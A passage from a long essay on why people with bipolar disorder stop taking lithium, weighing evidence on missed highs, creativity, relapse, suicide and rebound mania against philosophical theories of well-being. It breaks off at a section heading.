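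Recent research mostly shares that omission. HealthDay's *6 Reasons Bipolar Patients Don't Take Their Meds* (2021) describes a British review of 57 studies involving nearly 33,000 patients and professionals. The six factors were side effects, forgetting, fear of addiction, preferring another treatment, beliefs and knowledge about the disorder, and lack of support. *Association Between Adherence Barriers, Self-Reported Adherence, and Psychiatric Symptoms Among Adults*, an analysis of 129 people who had trouble taking their medication, measured knowledge, habit, communication style and readiness to change. *Qualitative Experience with an Adherence Promotion Intervention Among Individuals with Bipolar Disorder* (Kelley, Sajatovic and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a programme with modules on education, substance use, talking to clinicians and medication routines, but none devoted to the possibility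 that a participant would like to be hypomanic again. Researchers may have stopped asking whether patients miss the highs because this proved to be an unimportant reason for stopping medication, but they will also keep failing to find it if they don't ask.

### Four reasons that are easily confused

Suppose Amira, who was still glad of her good week a month later, stops taking lithium. Her psychiatrist writes "refuses medication" in the notes. She might have meant at least four things by stopping.

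She might want that week back. If so, she misses the highs in the strict sense, and in her case the treatment does suppress a pleasure she values. A drug with fewer side effects would not satisfy her unless it left hypomania alone, because she objects to the drug's intended effect.

Amira might instead say that music leaves her cold and that she felt nothing at her sister's wedding. This is emotional blunting, which Dols, Brennikmeijer and van Os (2026) list in *Living With Bipolar Disorder and Medication PRN* among the troublesome effects of preventive drugs. She is again losing good feelings, and her complaint is perhaps stronger than before, since nobody thinks that joy at a wedding is a symptom. But she and her psychiatrist do not disagree in principle, because the psychiatrist does not want her to be numb either and can try a lower dose or a different drug. In Sweden, patients initiated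 29 of the 31 stops in which blunting played a part, which may mean that doctors take it less seriously than they should.

A patient who says "I miss feeling things" could mean either of these, and a doctor who has learned to expect patients to miss their highs may misinterpret the remark.

Amira might instead feel well and see no need for the tablets. Taking them need not deprive her of any pleasure. She believes she will stay well without lithium, which may be false and is hard to check while she is still taking it. In *Attitudes and beliefs among patients treated with mood stabilizers*, a survey of patients with depressive or bipolar disorders, 77% agreed that as long as you take these drugs you don't really know whether they are necessary. A 26-year-old woman with bipolar I disorder, quoted in *Medication non-adherence in re-admitted patients at a psychiatry hospital*, had thought that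 once the pills made you feel better you could stop taking them at any point. She attributed her decision to ignorance, so it would be a mistake to say she was chasing a high.

But Amira may feel so well because hypomania has already begun. In that case, she would be stopping lithium because her elevated mood makes the drug seem absurd, not because she wants to become high. Case notes seldom let us distinguish hypomania from an ordinary good mood.

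Finally, Amira might object to a tablet controlling her moods. This was one of patients' leading reasons in both 1979 and 2003. She could reasonably object even if lithium made her happier, because her concern would be who or what runs her life. In the same survey of attitudes, 37% of patients agreed that mood stabilizers give you less control over your thoughts and feelings, and 42% agreed that they can alter your personality. Some people with this objection would accept the drug if they had more say over when and how much they took.

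Dols and colleagues describe a patient who has arranged something like this. John, a 54-year-old Dutch businessman with bipolar I disorder, takes the antipsychotic olanzapine only when he judges that he needs it. He records his sleep and mood daily and decides in advance how long he will allow himself to feel manic before he changes his behaviour or takes a tablet. He seems to want both control and some room for elevation, so no single reason fits him neatly. But the police arrested him several times during protests in the pandemic, and he spent three days in hospital against his will before a judge declined to uphold the admission. The case shows that a person can refuse continuous treatment and still set a limit on the highs, but a single favourable account, which John helped to write, can't show that the method is safe for others.

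The reasons can occur together, and 37% of the Swedish episodes had more than one recorded reason. A practical way to tell them apart is to ask what would persuade the patient to take the drug: a lower dose, evidence that they would relapse, more control over the treatment, or nothing short of keeping the hypomania. Only patients who give the last answer are refusing the drug to protect the elevated state itself.

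### Fear of losing creativity

Polatin and Fieve's creative patients also worried about their work, a concern that overlaps with missing the highs but is distinct from it. A composer may refuse lithium because hypomania feels marvellous, or because she writes her music when she is hypomanic. If she is protecting her work, she might refuse lithium even if she found hypomania exhausting.

Mogens Schou, a Danish psychiatrist, played a major part in establishing lithium as a preventive treatment. For *Artistic Productivity and Lithium Prophylaxis in Manic-Depressive Illness*, Schou (1979) asked 24 artists with manic-depressive illness, now called bipolar disorder, how lithium had affected their productivity. Twelve said they had become more productive, six reported no change, and six said they had become less productive. Schou suggested that the effect depends on the severity and type of the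 illness, the person's sensitivity to the drug, and whether they usually made use of their manic episodes.

People often cite this study to reassure artists, and the main result is plausible. Someone who loses months of every year to depression or hospital may well paint more once the episodes stop. But Schou chose artists for whom lithium had prevented or considerably reduced further episodes, so anyone who quit the drug because they had stopped producing work would probably not have been included. The artists judged their own output, there was no comparison group, and producing more paintings doesn't mean producing better ones. Even in this favourable sample, a quarter reported a decline, so an artist who fears one has some reason to.

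Schou's later article *Lithium Prophylaxis* lists the claim that lithium curbs creativity among widely held views that needed revision. A small experiment points the other way. *Effects of lithium carbonate on associative productivity and idiosyncrasy in bipolar outpatients* tested 22 patients with settled moods every week while they took lithium, then during two weeks on a placebo and two weeks back on lithium. Off the drug, patients wrote down more associations, and more unusual ones. Both effects reversed when they resumed it.

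This design is stronger than Schou's in one way, because each patient served as their own comparison, but it measures something much narrower. Producing many odd associations is at most one part of writing a good poem, and two weeks is too short to show how years without severe episodes affect a career. The two findings are compatible, because lithium may slightly reduce the flow of ideas while giving many people far more time when they are well enough to use them.

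### How many refusals are for the sake of good feeling?

No study directly measures how often people stop lithium because they miss the highs, but the Swedish figures allow a rough upper limit. Of the 334 stops that patients initiated, the notes record refusal in 34, feeling well in 26 and emotional blunting in 29. These reasons are the most likely to include missing the highs. If no stop involved more than one of them, and all were really about the highs, they would account for 27% of the 334. That is far too high, since many people who say they feel well or numb mean just that. Refusals alone account for 10%, and some of those must reflect other objections. The Boston figure of 15% for all mood-related reasons, including depression, is consistent with a low share.

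A fair estimate is that 5% to 10% of patients' decisions to stop lithium are mainly attempts to keep or regain an elevated state. If we also count decisions to stop because of emotional blunting, since those patients want good feelings back too, the share rises to perhaps 15% or 20%. Missing the highs is probably a secondary reason more often than this, when the main reason is a side effect or disagreement with the diagnosis.

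The estimate could well be too low, because it comes from people who accepted lithium and whose doctors recorded a reason for stopping. Dols and colleagues cite a Dutch population survey in which only 43% of people who had ever met the criteria for bipolar disorder had used medication in the past year. People who have never wanted treatment hardly appear in research on why patients stop it.

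## What does an untreated elevated state cost, and what does preventing it cost?

Some people who stop lithium to get their highs back are making a mistake even by their own standards, because they will feel worse over the following year than if they had stayed on it. Clinicians who say this are using the argument from consequences, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Elevated states lead to damage, or to depression, that outweighs the pleasure they bring.
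2. Treatment prevents these states, and the depressions that go with them, at a lower cost.
3. Treatment therefore leaves the person better off, even if we count only how good or bad they feel.

The argument allows that nothing is wrong with the pleasure itself, and it leaves open whether pleasure is the right thing to count. Amira could be right about everything she enjoyed in her good week and still have a reason to take the drug. But both premises are empirical claims, and how well they hold varies a great deal between patients.

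### How much of the elevation feels good?

Many manic episodes involve little euphoria for treatment to take away. In *Elevated versus irritable mood*, Coelho, Machado and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 people admitted to a Porto hospital with mania, and classed only 40% as having elevated mood and the rest as irritable. This two-way classification is crude because a patient can go from elated to furious within hours, and people who enjoy their manias without trouble are less likely to be admitted. We also can't assume the same proportion for hypomania.

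Misery is also common among people with mania in drug trials. *Clinical research diagnostic criteria for bipolar illness (CRDC-BP)* describes an analysis of 2,179 trial participants with acute mania, in which 644 (30%) met the criteria for a mixed episode. When the researchers grouped participants by symptoms, the depressive group was the largest, at 54%, and the same groups appeared among people whose mania was supposedly pure. Other estimates of mixed states among manic patients range from 14% to 67%, according to *The structure of mania*, largely because researchers disagree about what counts as mixed.

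A person who stops lithium in the hope of another euphoric month could therefore get an irritable or frightening one like Ruth's.

### The depression that goes with it

Everyone with bipolar II has had a major depression, and so have most people with bipolar I. In *Prevalence of unipolar mania in bipolar I disorder*, Bartoli, Cavaleri and colleagues (2026) pooled 26 studies of 17,716 people with bipolar I and found that 21.1% had a history of mania but not depression. The figure was 14.9% in the better studies. Most people who have had one mania have already had depression or can expect it at some point.

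Depression often comes soon after an elevated episode, and doctors plan for it, but the sequence alone does not show that the high causes the low. A high could bring on a low through exhaustion, debt, shame or some biological reaction. If so, preventing the high would also prevent the low. But the illness might produce the two separately, and then a drug that removed only the highs would take away the patient's pleasure without reducing the depressions.

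Preventing the depressions is a reason to treat the disorder, even if treatment also ends the hypomania. But it is a reason to object to the hypomania itself only if the hypomania helps cause the depressions.

### Money, relationships and risk

Case histories often describe the other harms of elevated states, but figures are scarce. Luksaite and colleagues list gambling, substance use, infidelity, unwanted pregnancy and spending that ranges from buying a few pairs of shoes to buying property and risking bankruptcy. They add that people with bipolar disorder divorce more often and report more loneliness. But they give no rates, and depression also strains marriages and finances, so we can't tell how much of the harm would disappear if only the elevated states did.

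The damage also varies widely: several episodes may do almost no harm and the next may lose someone their house, so a person's own record is a poor guide. If one episode in five ended in serious loss, a person would still have about a 26% chance of getting through six episodes without any, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that their highs were harmless. Daniel may have had several good springs before the one in which he spent his sister's savings.

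### How elevation can feed itself

Somebody who enjoys hypomania might hope to keep it at a pleasant level. Two psychological models suggest why this could be difficult.

Warren Mansell and colleagues proposed the integrative cognitive model in 2007. It concerns appraisals, the interpretations people give to changes in their own mood, energy and thinking. Suppose a woman notices that her thoughts are racing and takes this as a sign of great intelligence. She might try to speed them up further by taking a stimulant or seeking out lively company, actions the model calls ascent behaviours. These raise her energy, which seems to confirm her interpretation, so she does more of them.

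She may also fear that racing thoughts mean she is losing her mind, and withdraw from people to slow herself down. According to the model, the conflict between these two extreme appraisals makes her mood unstable. Either may be true, since she may have been brilliant, or had a breakdown, in an earlier episode. The problem is that she applies them to small, ambiguous changes, such as a brief rise in energy.

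*When my Moods Drive Upward There Is Nothing I Can Do* (2017) reviewed 31 studies, only six of which followed people over time. People with bipolar disorder endorsed both kinds of appraisal more than people without a disorder did. In one group of patients, positive appraisals of high energy predicted more activation four weeks later, partly because of ascent behaviours. But the two studies that followed patients for about six months found no link with later mania. The model therefore has reasonable support as an explanation of short-term rises in mood, but much less for full manic episodes.

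Gruber (2011) describes a similar loop in *Can Feeling Too Good Be Bad?* and calls it positive emotion persistence. People with bipolar disorder notice pleasant things more readily and try harder to feel good, so they respond with more joy and pride. They then dwell on the feeling, which makes the next surge more likely. Dwelling on it can also stop them from noticing things that would temper it, such as a relative's worried face. Preliminary research found that people with stronger reward-related emotions had more severe manic symptoms later, but Gruber acknowledges that direct evidence on relapse and impairment was still needed.

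If these models are even partly right, enjoying the state helps drive it upward, so a plan to stay at the pleasant level may fail. The models also suggest that a person could learn to notice a lift in mood without amplifying it, much as John, the Dutch businessman, sets himself limits. This would take away less pleasure than preventing elevation altogether. *Cognitive behavioural therapy in comparison to treatment as usual in young adults* describes a trial of talking therapy for people at high risk of bipolar disorder. The trial measures changes in appraisals and ascent behaviours because the therapy may work through them.

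### How often does hypomania become mania?

Clinicians often justify treating hypomania by saying that it may turn into mania, but the strength of this reason depends heavily on the diagnosis. Between 5% and 15% of people with bipolar II later develop bipolar I, but this happens over many years, so the risk per episode must be far lower. If 10% of people with bipolar II eventually had a manic episode, and each person had 20 hypomanic episodes in a lifetime, about one hypomanic episode in 200 would turn into mania.

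A person with bipolar I has already been manic at least once, so a hypomanic week could well be the start of another manic episode. There seems to be no good estimate of how often that happens. Doctors also have little to help them identify the people at risk, although *Risk for bipolar spectrum disorders associated with positive urgency* cites research in which people who were more sensitive to rewards were more likely to progress from bipolar II to bipolar I.

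If Amira has bipolar II, the danger of mania is a weak reason to raise her dose, and her psychiatrist would do better to talk about depression. If she has been manic before, the same six days seem much more dangerous.

### What lithium prevents

The second premise, that treatment prevents these episodes, has better evidence. *Lithium for prevention of mood episodes in bipolar disorders* (Severus, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) combined seven randomised trials that compared lithium with a placebo in 1,580 people. For every 100 people who would have relapsed into any mood episode on placebo, 66 relapsed on lithium (relative risk 0.66). For mania, the figure was 52 (relative risk 0.52).

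For depression it was 0.78, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.59 to 1.03, which includes the possibility of no effect. A second statistical method gave a somewhat stronger and more certain result. Lithium probably prevents depression, but less reliably than it prevents mania.

This result complicates the argument from consequences. For a patient who loves being high and dreads being low, the main hedonic benefit of treatment has to come from fewer depressions, but lithium is better at preventing the highs.

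These are averages, and patients vary. About a third of people with bipolar disorder respond excellently to lithium, according to *Lithium-discontinuation-induced treatment refractoriness revisited*, and others still have episodes, but milder ones. The balance of benefit and harm is much better for an excellent responder than the trial averages suggest, and worse for someone who hardly responds. Patients can't know how well they will respond until they have taken the drug for some time.

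The trials also provide little evidence about bipolar II. Only two of the seven studied it, with 22 and 81 participants, some of whom took an antidepressant rather than lithium or placebo. A doctor who recommends lithium for bipolar II is relying largely on results from people with a different form of the illness.

Other drugs are not obviously a better choice than lithium. In seven trials that compared lithium with antiseizure drugs, Severus and colleagues found that lithium was better at preventing mania, with no clear difference for depression. Researchers have also studied lithium far more thoroughly. *Why is lithium [not] the drug of choice for bipolar disorder?* counts 21 randomised trials of lithium as a maintenance treatment, against four for valproate and three for lamotrigine.

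Results from ordinary clinics can look much more impressive. Pompili, Berardelli and colleagues (2025), in *New Episodes and Suicidal Risks in Bipolar and Major Depressive Disorder Patients*, followed 171 people with bipolar disorder in Rome for a year without lithium and then a year with it. The share who had a new episode fell from 31.0% to 9.9%. But doctors tend to add lithium after a bad period, so some patients would have improved anyway. Everyone also knew when patients were taking lithium, and most patients took other psychiatric drugs.

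### Does lithium prevent suicide?

Suicide is the gravest risk of bipolar disorder. *Effects of lithium on suicide and suicidal behaviour* (Nabi, Stansfeld and colleagues, 2022) cites long-term data in which about 3% of people admitted to hospital with bipolar disorder later died by suicide. Many psychiatrists believe lithium lowers this risk, and the observational evidence supports them. *Effect of psychotropic medications on suicide-related outcomes* (Kozhevnikova, Emilian and colleagues, 2026) pooled observational studies and found that people with bipolar disorder who took lithium had 62% lower odds of suicide and 40% lower odds of a suicide attempt.

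But people who take lithium differ from those who don't, partly because doctors may avoid giving a drug that is dangerous in overdose to the patients they worry about most. *Anti-Suicidal Effects of Lithium, Ketamine, and Clozapine* describes a Swedish register study of 51,535 patients that took the more careful approach of comparing the same people on and off the drug. It found 14% fewer suicide-related events during lithium treatment. This effect is much smaller, but it covers attempts as well as deaths, and people may stop lithium just as their condition is getting worse.

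Randomised trials could avoid these problems, but suicide is so rare that their results are imprecise. Nabi and colleagues found 12 trials with 2,578 participants, in which two people assigned to lithium and five in the comparison groups died by suicide. Those numbers are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm. *Lithium in the prevention of suicide in adults* (Riblet, Shiner and colleagues, 2022) found 70% lower odds of suicide with lithium in seven trials, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. It would have been significant if one death from an opioid overdose had been counted as a suicide.

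Part of the dispute is over whether to include trials in which nobody died. *Prevention of suicidal behavior with lithium treatment* left out trials with no suicidal acts and found that lithium halved the odds of suicides and attempts combined. In *Uncertainty about lithium and suicide*, Moncrieff, Stansfeld and colleagues (2025) object that excluding such trials gives too much weight to small trials in which a death happened to occur. They have a point, since a trial with no deaths in either group is still evidence about how rare deaths are.

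Lithium probably prevents some suicides, though fewer than the largest observational figures imply. The timing of the risk also matters to the argument about euphoria. Among patients in Rome with bipolar disorder or depression, everyone who attempted suicide during the year on lithium still had mood symptoms. *Prevalence and characteristics of unipolar mania in a low-income country setting*, a study from rural Ethiopia, reports that 2% of people who had only manias had attempted suicide, compared with 11.6% of the other people with bipolar disorder. Suicide risk is therefore a strong reason to prevent depressions and mixed states, but a weaker reason to prevent euphoria in the few people who never have either.

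### The risk created by stopping

One unusual risk of lithium comes from stopping it. Mania can return quickly, perhaps sooner than it would have without treatment. Psychiatrists call this rebound mania.

The main early evidence on stopping lithium is *Risk of recurrence following discontinuation of lithium treatment in bipolar disorder*, a 1991 analysis of 14 studies by Suppes and colleagues. The 257 patients had taken lithium for an average of 30 months. More than half of the new episodes came within ten weeks of stopping. A quarter of patients had another manic episode within 2.7 months, but it took 14 months for a quarter to have another depressive episode.

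Goodwin (1994), in *Recurrence of Mania after Lithium Withdrawal*, estimated what this implied for people who take lithium only briefly. His baseline was 50 patients in Edinburgh who had recovered from a first episode and had not taken lithium. He assumed that half of those who stopped lithium would relapse within three months. On that assumption, the point at which half the patients have had another episode comes about 20 months earlier if they take lithium for six months and stop than if they never start.

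Goodwin's central assumption looks too pessimistic, because in the 1991 analysis it took five months for half the patients to relapse. But he repeated the calculation with a relapse rate of 30%, and taking lithium for six or twelve months still did more harm than good. He had also assumed that nobody relapses while taking the drug, which favours lithium. He concluded that patients should not start preventive lithium unless they and their doctors understand that it means at least two years of treatment. He thought three years was probably the minimum worth aiming for.

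Stopping lithium gradually seems to reduce the risk of relapse. *Lithium Treatment Over the Lifespan in Bipolar Disorders* describes a study of 64 patients in which 94% of those who stopped within two weeks relapsed over five years, compared with 53% of those who took two to four weeks. However, the patients were not assigned to stop quickly or slowly, and someone who stops abruptly may already be becoming manic. Doctors still have good reason to advise a gradual reduction, but a patient who wants hypomania back and expects the doctor to object may not ask for advice.

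Many people who stop lithium come to no obvious harm. *Clinical course and need for hospital admission after lithium discontinuation* compared the two years before stopping with the two years after. Hospital admissions rose for about 33% of patients, fell for 10% and did not change for 57%. Involuntary admissions rose for 13% and fell for 2%. People often stop after being well for some time, so the earlier period may have been unusually good, and the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of stopping.

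Some patients also fear that lithium won't work if they go back to it. *Discontinuation of psychotropic medication* finds no strong evidence for this in general, although it reports signs of a weaker response in about 15% of patients across seven studies.

Rebound makes the case for staying on lithium stronger than the case for starting it. If a person stops and becomes manic within weeks, part of that mania may result from having taken the drug. Some of the relapses on placebo in the trials may also have been rebounds. Severus and colleagues excluded studies that took patients off lithium after two months or more of stability, but in one of the largest trials they kept, doctors had stabilised everybody on lithium before switching some to placebo.

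### What taking it costs

Besides the diarrhoea and tremor that led many Swedish patients to stop, lithium can cause weight gain and diabetes insipidus. This condition is unrelated to ordinary diabetes; the kidneys cannot concentrate urine, and the person is constantly thirsty. Lithium can also make the thyroid underactive, which doctors usually treat with a daily hormone tablet. Over years of use it can damage the kidneys, which is one reason patients need regular blood tests. *Controversies in bipolar disorder; role of second-generation antipsychotic for maintenance therapy* also lists small impairments in verbal learning and memory.

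Kidney damage can force a patient to stop taking a drug that works. De Andrés-Lobo, Vallecillo Adame and colleagues (2024), in *Lithium withdrawal and relapse in bipolar disorder when kidney function deteriorates*, describe a 49-year-old man in Spain, a patient since the age of 18, who had to stop lithium for this reason and then relapsed.

The trials provide a rough measure of how people weigh these burdens. Participants on lithium were about a third more likely than those on placebo to drop out for reasons other than a mood episode. They were also 69% more likely to complete the trial without relapsing or dropping out, so on average the protection outweighed the extra dropouts. But dropout rates miss side effects that people put up with, and a trial of a year or two can't measure the burden of living with a tremor for twenty years. None of these results counts the loss of a good mood as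 a harm.

### A ledger for one year

Suppose we could score each of a person's days by how good it felt, with zero as neutral. The numbers here are invented. An ordinary day scores +2, an elevated day +7 and a depressed day −6. Without treatment, the person has 40 elevated days and 120 depressed days a year. Treatment removes all the elevated days and half the depressed ones.

| Invented case | Elevated days (+7) | Depressed days (−6) | Ordinary days (+2) | Total for the year |
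|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 40 | 120 | 205 | −30 |
| Treated | 0 | 60 | 305 | 250 |
| Untreated, never depressed | 40 | 0 | 325 | 930 |
| Treated, never depressed | 0 | 0 | 365 | 730 |

In the first pair of rows, treatment comes out 280 points ahead, so by the measure of pleasure the person should take the drug. They lose 200 points by giving up 40 wonderful days, each worth 5 points more than an ordinary one. They gain 480 points because 60 depressed days become ordinary ones, at 8 points each. Somebody who remembers the 40 days vividly and the 120 as a blur could easily get this wrong.

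In the second pair, the drug and the elevated days are the same as before, and the only difference is that the illness includes no depressions to prevent. Treatment still takes 200 points from the person and has no benefit, so they are better off untreated.

The result for the typical patient is also less certain than it appears in the first two rows, which are based on treatment halving the depressed days. If lithium instead reduced depressed days by 22% and elevated days by 48%, in line with the trial results, the treated year would have about 21 elevated days, 94 depressed days and 250 ordinary ones, for a total of 83 points. These percentages are only a rough translation, since the trials counted people who relapsed, not days. Treatment would still score higher, but by 113 points instead of 280. Side effects that took a third of a point off every day would cancel that advantage.

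Other changes to the ledger favour treatment. Debts from an elevated month may outlast it. If they lowered every ordinary day from +2 to +1, the untreated person who never gets depressed would finish the year on 605, below the treated person's 730. The ledger also leaves out the risk of death.

We can't settle a real case this way, because nobody has reliable daily scores and people may reasonably disagree about how many ordinary days a marvellous one is worth. But the exercise shows what a patient and doctor should try to find out: how many depressed days the patient has, how many of them the drug prevents, what harm has followed the highs, and how burdensome the tablets are. A mood diary kept for a year before and after starting treatment would answer some of these questions better than any general rule.

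### Mania without depression

People with unipolar mania, who have manias but no depressions, are the hardest case for the argument from consequences. Bartoli and colleagues found that unipolar mania's share of bipolar I diagnoses ranged from 13% in North American samples to 41% in African ones, possibly because doctors in some places are more likely to miss depression.

The psychologist David Ho says he is one of these people. BPS Research Digest's *Psychologist who experiences mania without depression says "madness" can be enriching* (2016) summarises an essay in which he describes 17 episodes of elevated mood between 1997 and 2015, each lasting between a week and two months, with no depression in between. If the episodes lasted a month on average, he was elevated for about four weeks a year, not far from the 40 days in the ledger.

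Ho says he became more generous, empathic and loving. He danced almost nightly on a Mediterranean cruise, without inhibition for the first time, and other passengers stopped to watch. He also had insomnia, severe mental fatigue, some confusion and sometimes anguish. He once broke down in tears in front of a university class, and his episodes sometimes upset his friends and family. He says he learned to see an episode coming and take precautions, and overall he found the experience enriching.

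No one else has corroborated this account, and parts of it are hard to believe. Ho says he healed a badly injured knee by directing the energy in his body and suddenly became able to play the board game Go at an advanced level, so he may also be wrong about how well the episodes went. Still, he had 17 episodes over 18 years, and apparently none of them ruined his life. If his description is even roughly accurate, his future happiness gives little reason to prevent the next one.

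Ho may be unusual even among people with unipolar mania. Mehta (2014), in *Unipolar Mania*, reports that people with the condition tend to have better social and professional adjustment than others with bipolar disorder, but also more grandiosity and more psychotic symptoms. A meta-analysis by Bartoli, Nasti and colleagues (2023), *Characterizing the clinical profile of mania without major depressive episodes*, also found more hospital admissions. Mania can therefore do a lot of harm even if it never leads to depression. Mehta adds that lithium seems to work less well for this group, which weakens the second premise too, because a patient might have all the side effects and still have manias.

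Nobody can be sure of belonging to this group, because a person who has had one mania and no depression may not have been depressed yet. *Will mania survive DSM-5 and ICD-11?* reports that people with pure mania developed bipolar disorder with depression at a rate of 2.7% a year. The rate comes from only 33 patients, but if it held steady, about a quarter would change diagnosis within ten years.

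In the invented ledger, treatment leaves a person 280 points a year better off if they will be depressed and 200 points worse off if they won't. Treatment is therefore the better choice unless their chance of never being depressed is above 58%. After a first mania, a reasonable starting estimate of that chance is 15% to 21%, which favours treatment by a wide margin. After 17 episodes in 18 years without depression, the chance could well be above 58%. The argument from consequences can therefore be sound advice when a patient is newly diagnosed but become poor advice over the next two decades.

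### Harm to other people

The discussion so far has considered only the effects on the patient. Daniel's sister lost her savings, and that would be a reason to stop him even if he had the best year of his life and never regretted it. This reason does not depend on the patient's own good, so it would also apply to Ho if one of his episodes put somebody else in danger.

Relatives suffer many of the harms that Luksaite and colleagues list, including infidelity, debt and broken relationships. Counting the effects on relatives can easily change the totals. In the case without depressions, the untreated person was ahead by 200 points, but a wife who felt one point worse each day for 200 days would cancel that. A fair count would also include the people who gain, such as friends who enjoy the person's company or Amira's three new clients.

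However, harm to others does not automatically justify medication. If a sister's savings are at risk, the family can keep them out of Daniel's reach, and if other drivers are at risk, someone can take his keys, all without changing his elevated mood. Preventing the mood is easier to defend when the harm is serious and these narrower precautions have failed or come too late. This often happens in mania because the person is quick, persuasive and awake all night.

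The harm also has to be more than annoyance to justify treatment. Nobody suggests lithium for people without a diagnosis who exhaust their husbands for longer than Amira's six days because of a new baby or a political campaign.

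## Is an elevated state good for the person who has it?

Some elevated episodes end without a depression, a debt or an injured relative. If anything is wrong with those episodes for the person who has them, the problem must be the state itself. The argument from well-being is that something is wrong with the state, because a person can feel marvellous and still not be doing well.

Philosophers use "well-being" for how well a life is going for the person living it, as distinct from how much good that person does for others. Gillett points out in *The unwitting sacrifice problem* that the two could conflict in bipolar disorder. If the genes behind the illness also bring gifts that benefit everyone, society might want to keep those genes, even though the people who inherit them might suffer considerable net distress. Similarly, a manic month in which a composer writes a symphony may benefit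 listeners without being good for the composer.

### The case of Mr. M.

*Mild mania and well-being* (Moore, Hope and Fulford, 1994) describes a patient, called Mr. M., who alternated between refusing and accepting medication. His desires and aims in life were radically different on and off the drugs. A doctor could not find out what was best for him by asking what he was trying to achieve, because his answer depended on whether he was taking them.

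Mr. M.'s elevated states were mild, close to hypomania, so the case doesn't depend on delusions or arrest. Moore and colleagues use it to test the three kinds of theory of well-being that philosophers usually distinguish: hedonist, desire and objective list theories (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Well-Being*). They conclude that none of the three deals adequately with his case.

### If pleasure is what counts

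Hedonism about well-being is the view that a life goes well for someone to the extent that it is pleasant. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, Sumner (1992) distinguishes it from two other views with the same name: that people always act to get pleasure, and that pleasure is the only thing of value. Someone could therefore believe that only pleasure makes Mr. M.'s life good for him and still think other things matter, such as fairness to his family.

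Sumner also finds two accounts of pleasure in the classical utilitarians. On Jeremy Bentham's account, all pleasures share a distinctive pleasant feeling, while on Henry Sidgwick's, a pleasure is a feeling that the person at least implicitly regards as desirable. Euphoria is a pleasure on both accounts. A restless, driven week that doesn't feel especially nice but that the person badly wants to continue might count as a pleasure on Sidgwick's account but not on Bentham's.

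On either account, Mr. M. has more pleasure when he is mildly manic, so hedonism implies that he is better off that way, at least while it lasts. Moore and colleagues count this against hedonism. But their objection works only if we are already confident that he is not better off in the elevated state, and a hedonist can reply that this confidence is a prejudice in favour of ordinary moods. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, gives roughly this reply. In a passage quoted in IEET's *Hypomania and the Hedonistic Imperative*, he complains that "toxic" medication brings euphoric people down to a duller level that passes for healthy. He thinks that the rest of us are chronically unwell by the standards of a happier future.

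A hedonist does not have to go that far, because lifetime hedonism counts all the pleasure and pain in a life, as the invented ledger did for a single year. For many patients, the total is better with treatment.

Lifetime hedonism still gives no grounds for calling the elevated state bad while it lasts. It also leaves out the change in what Mr. M. was trying to do with his life, which made his case hard. Under lifetime hedonism, two lives with the same amount of pleasure are equally good for him, even if in one he drops everything he has worked for.

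### If getting what you want is what counts

Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, whether or not they feel satisfied. These theories can explain why it would be bad for Mr. M. if his great project failed without his noticing.

The difficulty appears when we apply a desire theory over time. When Mr. M. is willing to take medication, taking it gives him what he wants, and when he later refuses it, stopping does. Then he becomes willing again. If his doctor goes along with him each time, he will spend his life going on and off treatment. Moore and colleagues point out that desire theories suggest this cycle is in his best interests.

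Alternating between two ways of living can work when one set of aims covers both, as it does for a fisherman who spends half the year at sea and half at home. Mr. M.'s aims on and off medication conflict. Suppose, to invent an example, that he wants to leave his job and write a novel when he is off medication, but wants a promotion when he is on it. If he keeps switching, he will probably get neither. Switching satisfies his wishes about tablets but frustrates most of his others, and he risks a rebound each time he stops lithium.

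A desire theorist can therefore deny that the cycle is best for him. If we count his long-term aims as well as his wishes about medication, he would do better to stay with one way of living, though the theory doesn't determine which one. Porter, in *Bipolar Disorder and Self-Determination*, distinguishes between governing oneself across changes of mood and governing oneself within each mood. Somebody who managed the second might make good use of the alternation by giving each mood its own projects, but this would be hard if the projects needed the same money or the support of the same spouse.

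The usual repair is to count only some desires. *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* (Schermer, 2011) explains that more sophisticated versions of the theory count preferences only after correcting for things that distort them, such as missing information. If we could exclude the desires that Mr. M. forms when he is elevated, the cycle would stop and the wishes he has on medication would take priority. But we would need a reason to exclude them that we would apply to anybody in any mood. It isn't enough that he formed them while manic, because whether mania spoils a desire is the point in dispute.

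Ignorance is one such reason. Daniel would not have put his sister's savings into a restaurant if he had appreciated the odds, so we can discount his wish without mentioning his diagnosis. Checking for ignorance rules out far fewer wishes in mild states, where a person may know the odds but care less about security.

We might instead count only settled desires, those that last. Suppose Mr. M. spends nine months of the year on medication and three months off it. If we weight his desires by how long he holds them, the medicated ones count for three times as much. Had he never started treatment, his unmedicated desires might have led by the same margin. The test favours whichever regime he already follows, so it can't help him choose between them.

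A more promising reason concerns how people in elevated states make decisions. *Mania, Urgency, and the Structure of Agency* (Porter, 2024) argues that mania makes everything feel urgent, so that each reason to act seems to call for an immediate response. Porter's doctoral thesis quotes the actor Carrie Fisher, for whom in mania "every impulse feels like an edict from the Vatican", and also discusses Kay Jamison's manic shopping. Jamison once bought twelve snakebite kits, and on another spree about twenty Penguin paperbacks, thinking it would be nice if the penguins could form a colony. *Autonomy as an Ideal for Neuro-Atypical Agency* (Porter, 2023) interprets the episode as one in which Jamison knew that money was limited, but this fact had no weight in her decision.

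Urgency is a neutral reason to distrust a decision, since we also distrust what people decide in the last minute of an auction. But it counts mainly against snap decisions. If Mr. M. has wanted for several months to live without medication, and has thought about little else, we can't dismiss the wish as an impulse. Porter would not dismiss it either, arguing that urgency can make people less reliable without destroying the basic capacities that autonomy depends on. The most striking examples of urgency also come from full mania and may not apply to milder states.

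Michelle Maiese argues that people with mood disorders tend to get stuck in rigid habits of attention and behaviour, so that what they do does not match what they care about. If this were true of Mr. M. in his elevated states, it would be a good reason to discount some of his wishes. We would have to show that it was true of him, though, and apply the same standard to his depressions and to his colleague who can't stop working. An altered sense of time might be another reason. Martin, Gergel and Owen (2018), in *Manic temporality*, note that much of the language used to diagnose mania concerns time, from racing thoughts to faster speech. A person to whom next year seemed unreal would have difficulty weighing long-term consequences, but many healthy 19-year-olds have that difficulty too.

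Each of these reasons excludes some desires that people form in elevated states, but none excludes all the wishes Mr. M. has when unmedicated without also excluding much of what other people want.

### If some things are good for us anyway

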